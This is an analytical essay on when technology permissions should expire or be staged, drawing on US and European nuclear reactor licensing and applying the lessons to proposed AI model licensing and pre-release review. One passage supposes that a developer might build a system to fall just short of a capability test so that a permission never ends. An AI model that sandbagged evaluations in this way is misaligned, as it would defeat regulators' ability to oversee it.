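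In another illustrative example, a transformative technology brings a benefit of 10 at first. It then has an equal chance of turning out well, which brings another 30, or badly, which does harm of 40. If nobody can stop it, permitting it is worth 10 + 15 − 20 = 5. If society can stop it without any loss as soon as it turns out badly, permitting it is worth 10 + 15 = 25, so the ability to stop is worth 20. Stopping on a date fixed in advance would yield only the first 10, which is 5 more than if nobody could stop it. The other 15 of the 20 is option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, and comes from being able to see how the technology turns out before deciding.

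Stopping usually has a cost, *C*, because people have to replace what the technology did for them. Society bears this cost half the time, so the permission is worth 25 − *C*/2. Stopping is worthwhile only while *C* is below 40. Above that, stopping costs more than the harm it prevents, so the legislature has no good reason to refuse renewal, even though it legally can.

As dependence grows, so does *C*. If it starts at 4 and grows by 50 percent a year, it reaches 40 in about 5.7 years. At 10 percent a year it takes about 24. The term must be shorter than this, because legislators need time to decide and users need time to wind down. The longest safe term is

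*T* = ln(*H*/*C*₀)/ln(1 + *g*) − *D* − *W*,

where *H* is the harm that stopping would avoid, *C*₀ is the shutdown cost at the start, *g* is its yearly growth, *D* is the time needed to decide and *W* is the time needed to wind down. The table allows one year for each.

| Yearly growth in shutdown cost | Years until stopping no longer pays | Longest safe term in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 24.2 | 22.2 |
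| 25 percent | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| 50 percent | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 percent | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Legislators could drop *D* by finishing their review before the expiry date, but they would then be deciding on older evidence. The term must also be long enough for the evidence to arrive. If the harm would take five years to show up and the longest safe term is 3.7 years, no term meets both limits. The legislature would then have to refuse permission or slow the growth of dependence, for example by limiting how many hospitals may use the technology.

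Shutdown costs keep growing after a renewal, so a second term may need to be shorter than the first. If costs grow 50 percent a year, a first term of three years is short enough, because the shutdown cost is 13.5 when it ends. By the end of a second three-year term, the cost is 45.6 and stopping is no longer worthwhile. The rule would allow a second term of only about eight months. A legislature that wants to keep renewing for equal terms therefore has to hold shutdown costs down between renewals.

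A stricter limit applies if the evidence would arrive even if the legislature waited, perhaps because another country already uses the technology. A legislature that waits gives up the first 10, but it can see how the technology turns out and permit it only if the result is good, which is worth 15. Permitting it now is better only if 25 − *C*/2 is more than 15, so *C* must be below 20 when the time comes to stop. At 50 percent growth, *C* stays below 20 for four years, so the longest sensible term is two years.

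### Limits of the calculation

The result depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and *g* is hard to estimate for a technology that nobody has used yet. The formula also assumes that the harm stays at 40. If the harm grows by 20 percent a year as more people use the technology, a shutdown cost growing by 50 percent a year takes about ten years to overtake it instead of 5.7. In practice, evidence also rarely settles a question on a single day. An expiry date does not protect against a catastrophe that happens before it.

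Refusing permission can also do irreversible harm. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids spending that a government could not recover but allows warming that it could not undo. The death of a patient for lack of a new treatment is also irreversible. The chapter also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which option value justified protecting more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. A legislature may likewise gain more from better estimates of a technology's benefits and harms than from fine-tuning the length of the term.

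Arrow, Fisher and Henry established their result for choices that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. Economists have disagreed about how far it applies when the decision is how much of something to allow. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it holds widely and that the known exceptions are special cases. A more basic difficulty is that almost anything can count as irreversible. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. This is a good reason to ask how much would be lost by stopping instead of whether stopping is possible.

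### The 40-year reactor licence

American nuclear reactors are a useful test because their licences have fixed terms and a long record of renewals. The law allows an initial licence of up to 40 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor License Renewal Overview* says this limit was based on economic and antitrust considerations, not on limits of the technology. Utilities commonly took about 40 years to pay off a large power plant. The limit later took on some technical significance because engineers designed certain components to last 40 years.

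The 40-year term happens to fit the rule fairly well. In a comment to the NRC, the law firm Hopkins & Sutter (1990) explained that utilities plan replacement power 10 to 15 years before they need it. A 10-year licence would therefore be useless, because the owner would have to start planning for closure before the reactor opened. A 40-year licence leaves about 25 years of operation before anyone has to decide whether the reactor will close. Dependence on a single reactor also grows slowly after its first years, since its output is roughly constant. Owners have closed several reactors that still had years left on their licences. Closing all American reactors at once would be harder, because they produce about a fifth of the country's electricity, but their licences expire at different times.

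Nuclear plant owners can apply for renewal up to 20 years before a licence expires. The NRC renewed the licence of Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland in 2000, 14 years before it was due to expire. Deciding early leaves plenty of time to find other sources of power, but the NRC then has to predict how a plant will age. Petitioners asked the NRC (2012) to accept applications only in the last ten years of a licence, but it kept the 20-year window.

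### What a renewal review covers

A renewal can extend a reactor's license by up to 20 years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal* describes two parallel reviews, one of safety and one of environmental effects. For the safety review, the owner must identify every structure and component whose failure could affect safety and show how it will manage their ageing, if necessary with extra inspections. It must also redo any design calculation that assumed a 40-year life. NRC inspectors check samples of this work. The environmental review covers matters such as groundwater and the effect of cooling water on fish, and relies on a general study for problems that are much the same at every plant.

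The review does not cover everything that might have changed since the plant opened. In 2005 two local politicians asked the NRC to renew a licence only if the plant would qualify for a new one. Andrew Spano was the county executive of Westchester County, New York, the site of the Indian Point plant, and Joseph Scarpelli was the mayor of a New Jersey town about 18 miles from the Oyster Creek plant. The population of Scarpelli's county had grown from about 208,000 in 1970 to 511,000 in 2000, and he doubted that the roads could handle an evacuation. He also asked whether a reactor would get a licence despite such strong public opposition.

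The NRC denied the petitions in *Andrew J. Spano and Joseph C. Scarpelli; Denials of Petition for Rulemaking* (2006), arguing that evacuation plans and security matter every day a reactor runs, so it has to deal with problems as they arise rather than wait for a renewal that may be decades away. This is a good argument about safety if everyday oversight works, but it does not address Scarpelli's question about public opposition. The owner decides whether to apply for renewal, the NRC decides whether the plant can run safely, and nobody involved has to decide whether society still wants the plant.

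The owner of the Indian Point nuclear plant applied to renew its two reactor licences in 2007. In 2017, while the NRC was still reviewing the application, the owner made a separate agreement with New York State to close the plant early. The NRC renewed both licences in 2018, and both reactors had shut down by 2021.

### Why the NRC refuses so few renewals

The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* lists 98 reactors with renewed initial licences, two withdrawn applications and no refusals as of 6 January 2026. The owner of Crystal River 3 in Florida withdrew in February 2013, two weeks before closing the plant for good. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California withdrew in 2018, when it planned to close the plant. It later changed its mind and reapplied, and the new application was still pending in January 2026.

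Many owners have since applied for a second renewal, which lets a reactor run for up to 80 years in total. By June 2026, 25 reactors at 13 plants had one, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The NRC has also been approving renewals faster. It authorised 13 in 2025, as NucNet's *NRC will modernise regulatory approach to ‘safely reach licensing decisions faster’* reports. Early reviews took about 22 months, and the NRC later aimed for 18. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) announced that it had reviewed Robinson 2 in South Carolina within 12 months, a limit set by a presidential order. The reactor may now run until July 2050.

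The NRC does not appear to have refused any power reactor a renewal on the merits, but the review may still be more than a formality. An application is expensive, and an owner who expects to fail, or to face costly repairs, can close the plant instead of applying. Reviewers can also require extra inspections as a condition of approval.

Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, one of two plants chosen in the late 1980s to go first through license renewal, dropped out over doubts about the safety of its reactor vessel. Years of neutron bombardment had made the vessel's steel brittle, and a sudden rush of cold water in an accident might have cracked it. The owner maintained that the vessel would be safe until at least 2020. But in 1965 workers had removed the metal samples meant for monitoring the vessel, after two of them broke loose, so the owner had to rely on samples from a Belgian reactor. According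 to *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety* (Lochbaum, 2018), an NRC engineer dismissed part of the owner's case as "sophistry".

NRC staff eventually recommended closing the plant until the owner could show that the vessel was safe. The owner shut it down on 1 October 1991, and the NRC (1991) postponed the next day's meeting on the recommendation. The plant never reopened. The owner of the other lead plant, Monticello in Minnesota, then put its plans for renewal on hold, but obtained one in 2006.

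The record for Yankee Rowe contains no refusal, even though the scrutiny was severe enough to end the plant's bid to operate longer. Some of that scrutiny came from outside the NRC. Lochbaum credits both the NRC's engineers and pressure from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group he wrote for, which had petitioned for the plant's closure. One case from 1991 cannot show that reviews are strict today. A better test would be to count the repairs that owners make, and the plants they close, because they expect a review.

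### When the NRC shortened licences it had already renewed

A regulator may also revisit a renewal after granting it. In December 2019 the NRC gave the two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida their second renewals, which ran to 2052 and 2053. Its staff had relied on the general environmental study instead of examining every issue at the plant. Three environmental groups objected that the study covered only first renewals. The commission rejected this view at first but reversed itself in February 2022. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2022) pointed out that the regulation allowing staff to rely on the general study applied only to owners seeking "an initial renewed license".

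The NRC left the licences in force but moved their end dates back to July 2032 and April 2033, when the previous licences would have expired. In a separate order on the same day, the NRC (2022) similarly cut about 20 years from the licences for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* attacked the decision as a procedural blunder that electricity customers would pay for. The institute, which favours nuclear power, quoted a dissenting commissioner who called the reversal arbitrary because the NRC had already considered and rejected the same arguments.

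The NRC restored the Turkey Point dates in September 2024 after a new 240-page environmental review, as Nuclear News' *NRC restores expiration dates for renewed Turkey Point licenses* (2024) reports. Peach Bottom's licences again run to 2053 and 2054, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. No reactor had to stop in the meantime. Because the NRC had decided so early, it had about ten years to correct its mistake before the correction could affect the electricity supply. But the owners spent two and a half years unsure whether their plants would run into the 2050s, as they had expected.

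### Ten-year reviews in France

French reactors have no fixed expiry date, but the operator must carry out a full safety review every ten years, after which the nuclear safety regulator can set conditions for continued operation. The review covers ageing but also compares the plant with the requirements for newer reactors, which is part of what Spano and Scarpelli wanted. In 2021 the regulator allowed the 32 oldest reactors to run past 40 years, provided that EDF, the state-owned operator, made many improvements to bring their safety closer to that of its newest design.

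France's ten-year reactor review is only a review clause, but it may protect the public more than an American license renewal does, because it happens twice as often and the standard rises as technology improves. Neither process settles whether the public wants the plant. The French government closed the two reactors at Fessenheim in 2020 for political reasons, although the regulator had judged them fit to continue. A legislature that can agree only on a long term for a technology could still require frequent reviews within that term and require old systems to meet new standards.

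### Terms measured in events or capability

A legislature could set the term of a permission by amount of use instead of years. Damage to a reactor vessel depends on how many neutrons have hit it, so years are a poor measure of how much it has aged. Airlines likewise retire some jet engine parts after a fixed number of flights. A permit for surgical robots might run until they had performed 100,000 operations, whether that took two years or ten, because there would then be enough evidence for a serious review. Some proposals would give AI chips licences that run out after a set amount of computation.

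A calendar term is especially hard to set for AI. The system that legislators examined before granting a three-year permission may be obsolete within a year. Unless the law limits what its successors can do, the permission will cover systems that nobody had seen when it was granted. Reviews may also be too slow. The NRC completed its Robinson review at a record pace, but still took most of a year to check a single reactor of a familiar design. A legislature that spent as long on each AI permit would have to start work on the next renewal soon after finishing the last.

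A permission could end when a developer's new system passes a test that the approved one failed, such as working for a week without supervision. But the developer might delay the test or design the system to fall just short, and users can sometimes make an old system much more capable by connecting it to new tools. If nobody measures capability properly, the permission never ends. A safer rule would also set a date, and the permission would expire at whichever came first.

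A term could also depend on how much people rely on the technology. In the illustrative example, a legislature that doesn't know how fast dependence will grow could order a review when the shutdown cost reaches 13.5. The cost would reach that level in almost 13 years at 10 percent annual growth and in three years at 50 percent. But if the cost doubled every year, it would go from 13.5 to 40 in about 19 months, less than the two years allowed for deciding and winding down. The review would have to begin when the cost reached 10, about 16 months after the permission started, and by then there might be little evidence of whether the technology was doing any harm.

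## Dividing approval into stages

When evidence about a technology would arrive too late for any safe term, a legislature can still start small by dividing approval into stages and requiring a project to get new permission before each one. A regulator might allow surgical robots in five hospitals, then in fifty, then everywhere. If the robots in the first five injure too many patients, those hospitals can go back to human surgeons, because surgeons elsewhere have stayed in practice. Drug regulators have long worked this way. A company usually tests a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, and then often thousands, before it may sell it.

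Dividing approval into stages lets a society commit more money and people only as its evidence improves. Suppose a project costs 100 and has an even chance of proving safe (all figures are illustrative). If it proves safe, it brings in 160. If it proves unsafe, the regulator stops it and it brings in nothing. A developer who commits the whole 100 at the start loses 20 on average. If the first 10 pays for a trial that settles the safety question, the developer spends the other 90 only half the time and gains 25 on average. But if the danger would appear only after the developer had spent the full 100, dividing the approval would add paperwork with little benefit.

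### Why refusal gets harder at the end

A regulator has the best evidence when a project is finished, which is also when refusing it costs the most. Suppose a power plant costs $6 billion to build and will produce electricity worth $8 billion (again illustrative). Before construction, the regulator should refuse if it expects the plant to do more than $2 billion of harm. After construction, the $6 billion can't be recovered, so the regulator is right to refuse only if it expects more than $8 billion of harm. A safety problem expected to do $5 billion of harm would therefore justify refusing the plant before construction but not after.

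People also mistakenly count money they cannot get back when deciding whether to continue. In a 1985 paper, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported that theatregoers who had paid full price for a season ticket went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who had received a discount. Expectations add to the pressure on a regulator, because by the time a plant is ready, the town has planned its budget around the tax revenue and the utility has probably not arranged another source of power.

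The US Supreme Court considered this problem in a case brought by trade unions. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the reactor licensing authority, gave a company a construction permit for an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, later called Fermi 1, although the commission's own expert committee doubted that the available evidence could show it to be safe. The unions argued that the commission had to settle the safety question before construction began. In 1961 the court ruled against them, seven to two, holding that the commission could leave its full safety finding until the reactor was complete and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, thought that momentum would by then favour the company. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" he wrote. Fermi 1 got its operating licence, and part of its fuel melted in 1966,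 though nobody was hurt.

### Two reactor licences or one

Every American power reactor that opened before 2023 needed two main permissions. The company first applied for a construction permit, with a preliminary design and an analysis of the site. Government staff and a committee of outside experts reviewed the application, and a licensing board held a public hearing even if nobody objected. Some design questions could stay open if the regulator was reasonably confident the company would resolve them before finishing the plant. During construction the company completed the design and applied for an operating licence. The staff then examined the final design and the plant, and the public could ask for a second hearing.

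The second licence let the regulator use what it had learned since issuing the first. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, companies were building dozens of other plants. The NRC, which had taken over licensing by then, held back new operating licences for about a year. It then required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans before those plants could open.

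No licensing board had denied a plant an operating licence until January 1984, when one refused the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because the board had lost confidence in the owner's checks on its contractors' work. An appeal board sent the case back for more hearings, the owner produced more evidence about the quality of the work, and in October the licensing board approved the plant. The delay may well have answered a real safety question, but it also fits Douglas's prediction.

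Utilities complained that the second hearing could hold up a finished plant while interest accrued on its debts. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which Congress confirmed in 1992. A company can now get its site approved in advance and choose a standard design the NRC has already certified. The combined licence then authorises both construction and operation. It contains a long list of inspections and tests and the results the plant must achieve. The NRC must confirm that the finished plant meets those criteria before the owner may load fuel. An opponent can get a hearing at that point only by showing that the plant fails or will fail a criterion, and that the failure would endanger the public.

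The combined licence moves most of the argument to before construction, when the regulator can still refuse and only the planning work is wasted. But if the public changes its mind during construction, which can take many years, it can contest very little. Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the first plant to open under a combined licence, received it in February 2012 and began commercial operation in July 2023, more than eleven years later.

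Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in March 2011, before the NRC voted. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, wanted a binding condition that Vogtle would adopt the resulting safety improvements before it opened, but the other four commissioners outvoted him. A month later the NRC imposed several of those improvements by separate orders, which also covered Vogtle. The regulator can still act on new evidence under a combined licence, but it has to choose to intervene, whereas with two licences the owner had to wait until the regulator was satisfied.

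A single early decision is probably better for a certified design that other companies have already built, because construction should reveal few surprises. A second full decision is worth more when the technology is new and regulators expect to learn a lot during construction.

### Two finished plants that never opened

Austria's publicly owned utilities began building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf in 1972. By the time they finished it, public opposition had grown so much that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put the plant to a referendum, which he expected to win. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 percent voted against opening it, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed in office, and that December parliament unanimously banned nuclear power production in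 Austria without another referendum.

Construction had cost about 5 billion schillings. The owners kept the plant ready to start until 1985 in case Austria reversed its decision, and some estimates of the total loss reach 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Because the utilities were public, their customers and taxpayers paid for it. Austria could do without the plant's electricity because it got most of its power from rivers, and the utilities built a coal-fired plant nearby.

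The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, got further. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, received a construction permit in 1973. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a workable plan for evacuating people within about ten miles of a plant. Long Island is so narrow that many residents east of Shoreham would have had to drive past the reactor to escape. In February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that a safe evacuation was impossible. Governor Mario Cuomo also refused to take part in any evacuation plan.

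The company wrote its own evacuation plan, to be carried out by its employees. The NRC let the company test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power from 1985. It also changed its rules so that it could judge a utility's plan without the state's cooperation. But in February 1989 the company agreed to sell Shoreham to the state for one dollar, in return for higher electricity rates. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, and the company never used it.

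Shoreham cost nearly $6 billion, against an estimate of less than $100 million in the 1960s. State regulators had blamed about $1.4 billion of that on bad management and made the company's shareholders absorb it, but customers paid for much of the rest through some of the highest electricity bills in the country. Even the brief tests had made parts of the reactor radioactive, so dismantling it added roughly $180 million to the cost.

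Austrian voters and New York politicians refused the plants, not the nuclear regulator, and most of them had no earlier approval of their own to defend. Cuomo could also offer the company a way to recover its money, which gave it a reason to stop fighting. But refusal was bearable mainly because neither plant had ever supplied customers with power. Billions were lost, but no hospital or factory relied on the electricity. Stopping a project after large sunk costs is embarrassing and expensive, but it can be dangerous once people depend on the technology. A final stage can therefore still work late in a project, as long as it comes before people start using the technology. Two successful refusals can't show how often that happens, and Byron's history is probably closer to the usual result.

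### Licences for AI models

Training and then releasing an AI model is a little like building a reactor and then switching it on. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung et al., July 2023) suggests that governments might require a licence to release the most capable models and perhaps another to develop them, since thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release. It also acknowledges that licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models of the time. Two years later a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have barred companies from deploying an advanced system until it met safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy would have run the tests, which included deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

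A combined licence would suit AI badly. The NRC can list in advance the results a finished reactor must achieve, because engineers know what a safe reactor of that design should do. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Even then, testers can learn a great deal about a model but can't tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner. A regulator who approved both training and release at the start would be approving a model that nobody could yet describe. Regulators therefore need to make a decision after training, and probably more than one.

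Companies can also use a model internally before releasing it. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write most of its code may come to depend on the model before the public knows it exists. If approval is required only for release, the approval process doesn't cover this stage.

### The June 2026 executive order

The United States already has a form of pre-release review. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, uses classified tests of a model's ability to attack or defend computer systems to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model." A model that was dangerous only in some other way, such as by helping people make biological weapons, would not meet that definition.

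The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to select. These partners get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In effect, the order creates three stages of access, with the government first, selected organisations second and everyone else last. It describes the arrangement as voluntary and authorises no mandatory licence.

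Companies have had less choice in practice. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration and warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Earlier that month the government had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both events as proof that the order had become an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) later reached the same conclusion.

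Outsiders can't check how the system works. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. In reactor licensing, by contrast, applicants know the criteria and neighbours can attend a hearing.

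The order sets no expiry date for itself or for a model that has been through the process. But a president can revoke an executive order at any time, so the review could end long before the models it cleared go out of use.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the tests. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for a law requiring them at every company.

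Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the Secretary did not step in, a model that had met the standards could be released, whereas a developer under MONITOR would have to wait for approval.

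The draft also covers the period before a model exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's models became more capable, or how much computing power and other inputs went into them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers are the closest equivalent in the current bills to a construction permit.

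The government could also use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin, long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

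The FRONTIER Act is less demanding. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July version let developers decide whether to release even seriously dangerous models. The revised bill would let the government block such models, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Waiting before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a stage that depends on time. In a September 2026 essay, he urged the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to do so and that it paused training of its most capable models. But these steps were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

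In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out what legislation should require. A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training.

A fixed wait is practical because enforcing it doesn't require a perfect test. It also comes before the developer's research depends on the new model, and before that model can pass its faults on to a successor. But if the evaluators are still unsure on day 90, the wait ends anyway unless the government uses its power to block the work. A wait of 60 or 90 days would also be too short to reveal a danger that takes a year of ordinary use to appear.

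| Proposal | What triggers the stage | Who decides | Evidence | Does approval expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A model passes a classified threshold for cyber capability | The NSA director decides what is covered; participation is officially voluntary | Classified tests and government access for up to 30 days | No end date in the order |
| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Tests by independent organisations | No expiry described by Hashim and colleagues |
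| SAFE AI Act draft | A developer wants to use a frontier model internally or release it | The Commerce Secretary can block release | Tests by government evaluators against federal standards | No expiry described by Hashim and colleagues |
| Amodei's wait | A much stronger model is about to help build the next one | The law sets the wait; the government could block risky training | Risk assessments and outside tests | The wait itself ends after 60 to 90 days |

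Nearly all of these checks come before the public has the model, when refusal should be bearable, as it was at Zwentendorf. But dependence grows mostly after release, and none of the proposals clearly requires a fresh decision on an approved model at that point, whereas even a reactor's operating licence expires. A law could continue the stages after release by letting a model serve a limited number of customers at first and requiring a new permission for wider use. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 was an improvised version of this. Each permission could also have its own expiry date.

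### Who would do the checking

The NRC has thousands of staff and decades of experience reviewing reactors, while AI has no comparable regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement is only as strong as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's capacity to keep up with every new frontier model. In November the Center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about their independence.

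An overworked regulator can either keep developers waiting or approve models it has barely examined. Hasty approval becomes more tempting when a company has already spent heavily on training and its customers are expecting the product. Private verifiers could share the work, but Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that market to take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers.

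### Do approval requirements protect large companies?

Critics of licensing object that it protects established companies. Applying costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If approval for one model cost, say, $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it, while a company with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Large companies can also wait longer for a decision, and they have more influence over how legislators write the rules.

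They do try to use that influence. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft served the company's business interests, but criticizes it for being too weak and arguably making it harder for the government to stop a dangerous release. A large developer may prefer light rules for everyone to strict rules that also burden its rivals.

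The usual reply is to exempt small companies. In a statement from Congressman Obernolte's office, supporters of the July version of the FRONTIER Act said it would apply only to companies with substantial spending on AI research and development, so smaller ones could avoid the red tape. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the earlier Great American AI Act draft, a company needed more than $50 million in annual revenue to count as a frontier developer.

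This is a good answer for most start-ups, which are far from building a frontier model. It gets weaker as training becomes cheaper, because a small company might then build a dangerous model and still fall below the threshold. A capability test, like the one in Trump's order, would catch that model but also bring back the burden on its maker. The government could reduce the burden by paying for small developers' assessments, though a long wait for approval would still hurt them more than it would hurt a large company.

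Permanent approval gives a large developer an advantage if standards rise after its model is approved. A newcomer then has to meet the stricter standard, while the older model stays on sale under the old one. Expiring approvals would make both companies meet the current standard. That would be fairer to the newcomer, but the regulator could be much more reluctant to refuse the older model at renewal, because thousands of businesses might be using it.

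## Deciding what happens if nobody acts by the expiry date

A permission often reaches its expiry date before anyone has decided whether to renew it, because legislators deadlock, regulators fall behind, or companies apply late. The default rule then determines what happens to the permission, and some defaults give the expiry date almost no effect.

Under the five-year drone act, a deadlock grounded the drones. The act could instead have let them fly until the transport ministry ruled on the companies' renewal applications, given existing routes one more year and allowed no new ones, or handed the decision to the mayor. Depending on the default, the drones might stop on the night of the 2035 deadlock, a year later or never. The default also affects what people do before the expiry date, because anyone who gains from it has a reason to stall.

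### Vermont's attempt to make silence mean closure

The Vermont Yankee reactor opened in 1972 and supplied about a third of Vermont's electricity. It needed a federal licence and a state permit called a certificate of public good, which a three-member state board issued. Both the licence and the permit ran until 21 March 2012. When the energy company Entergy bought the plant in 2002, it accepted the board's power to decide whether the reactor could run past 2012 and waived any claim that federal law overrode that power.

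In 2006 the legislature gave itself the decision by passing Act 160. If legislators rejected an extension, or failed for any reason to approve one, Entergy's petition would stay pending and its certificate would expire, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont explained in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2012). A 2005 law, Act 74, had already set the same default for storing the spent fuel that the reactor would produce after March 2012. That default also deprived Entergy of a right of appeal. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit pointed out that Vermont's supreme court could review the board's decisions on storage but not the legislature's failure to approve it.

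In February 2010 the state Senate voted 26 to 4 against letting the reactor keep running. Entergy had just found a leak of radioactive tritium, after its executives had told state officials that the plant had no underground pipes carrying such material. The House never voted and didn't need to, because the Senate's refusal was enough to let the certificate expire.

The NRC renewed the federal licence in March 2011, allowing the reactor to run until 2032, and Entergy sued Vermont the following month. In January 2012 the district court struck down Act 160 and the storage provision because it concluded that safety concerns lay behind both, and only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. The appeals court upheld that part of the decision in August 2013, with Judge Susan Carney concurring reluctantly in a separate opinion. Two weeks later Entergy announced that it would close the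 plant anyway, mainly because cheap natural gas had pushed down the price of electricity. The reactor shut down in December 2014, 33 months after the date on its certificate.

Vermont chose about the strictest default possible, but it made no difference because a state cannot close a reactor on safety grounds. The power to refuse has to rest with a body whose refusal is legally binding. The district court left Vermont free to refuse a certificate for reasons that federal law does not reserve to the federal government, and the board's criteria included the stability of the power supply and the effect on the state's economy. If the legislature had left the decision with the board, a refusal on those grounds would have had a better chance in court, especially since Entergy had waived its main objection. States that want AI permissions to expire run a similar risk, because Congress could override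 them with a law like the draft Great American AI Act.

### Licences that continue while the regulator decides

Vermont's general licensing law has a milder default than Act 160. A licence that comes up for renewal stays valid until the agency makes a final decision. The federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 has a similar rule, which lawyers call timely renewal. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity files a complete application on time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. For reactors, the NRC normally requires the application at least five years before the licence expires.

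Timely renewal protects owners from a slow regulator. Without it, opponents could close a sound reactor just by prolonging the hearings. But it also lets owners benefit from delay, with no limit on how long the delay can last. The licence for Indian Point 2, one of the two New York reactors whose review took 11 years, was due to expire in September 2013. The reactor ran for almost five more years before the NRC renewed the licence.

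The NRC went further to avoid an accidental closure at Diablo Canyon, California's only nuclear plant. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, had withdrawn its first application, but in 2022 the state, fearing power shortages, asked it to keep the plant open. By then less than three years remained on either reactor's licence, so the company could no longer meet the five-year deadline. The NRC exempted the company, which applied in November 2023, and the old licences stayed in force during the review. When the NRC renewed them in April 2026, Unit 1 had run about 17 months past its original expiry date, 2 November 2024, and Unit 2 had run about seven months past its own.

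The NRC wants applications five years ahead so that it can finish its review before a licence expires. It accepted, when it waived that deadline, that Unit 1's review would probably outlast the licence. That was defensible, since California wanted the electricity and NRC inspectors stayed at the plant throughout. But an owner who expects an exemption has less reason to apply early, and the more people depend on a plant, the harder it will be for a regulator to refuse one.

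California's own law has the opposite default. The renewed federal licences let the reactors run until 2044 and 2045, but the plant will close in 2030 unless state legislators grant an extension, as *Local officials push Sacramento to extend nuclear power plant operations* reports (Baustin, 2026). In August, Governor Gavin Newsom left that decision to his successor, according to *Newsom won't extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030* (Velie, 2026).

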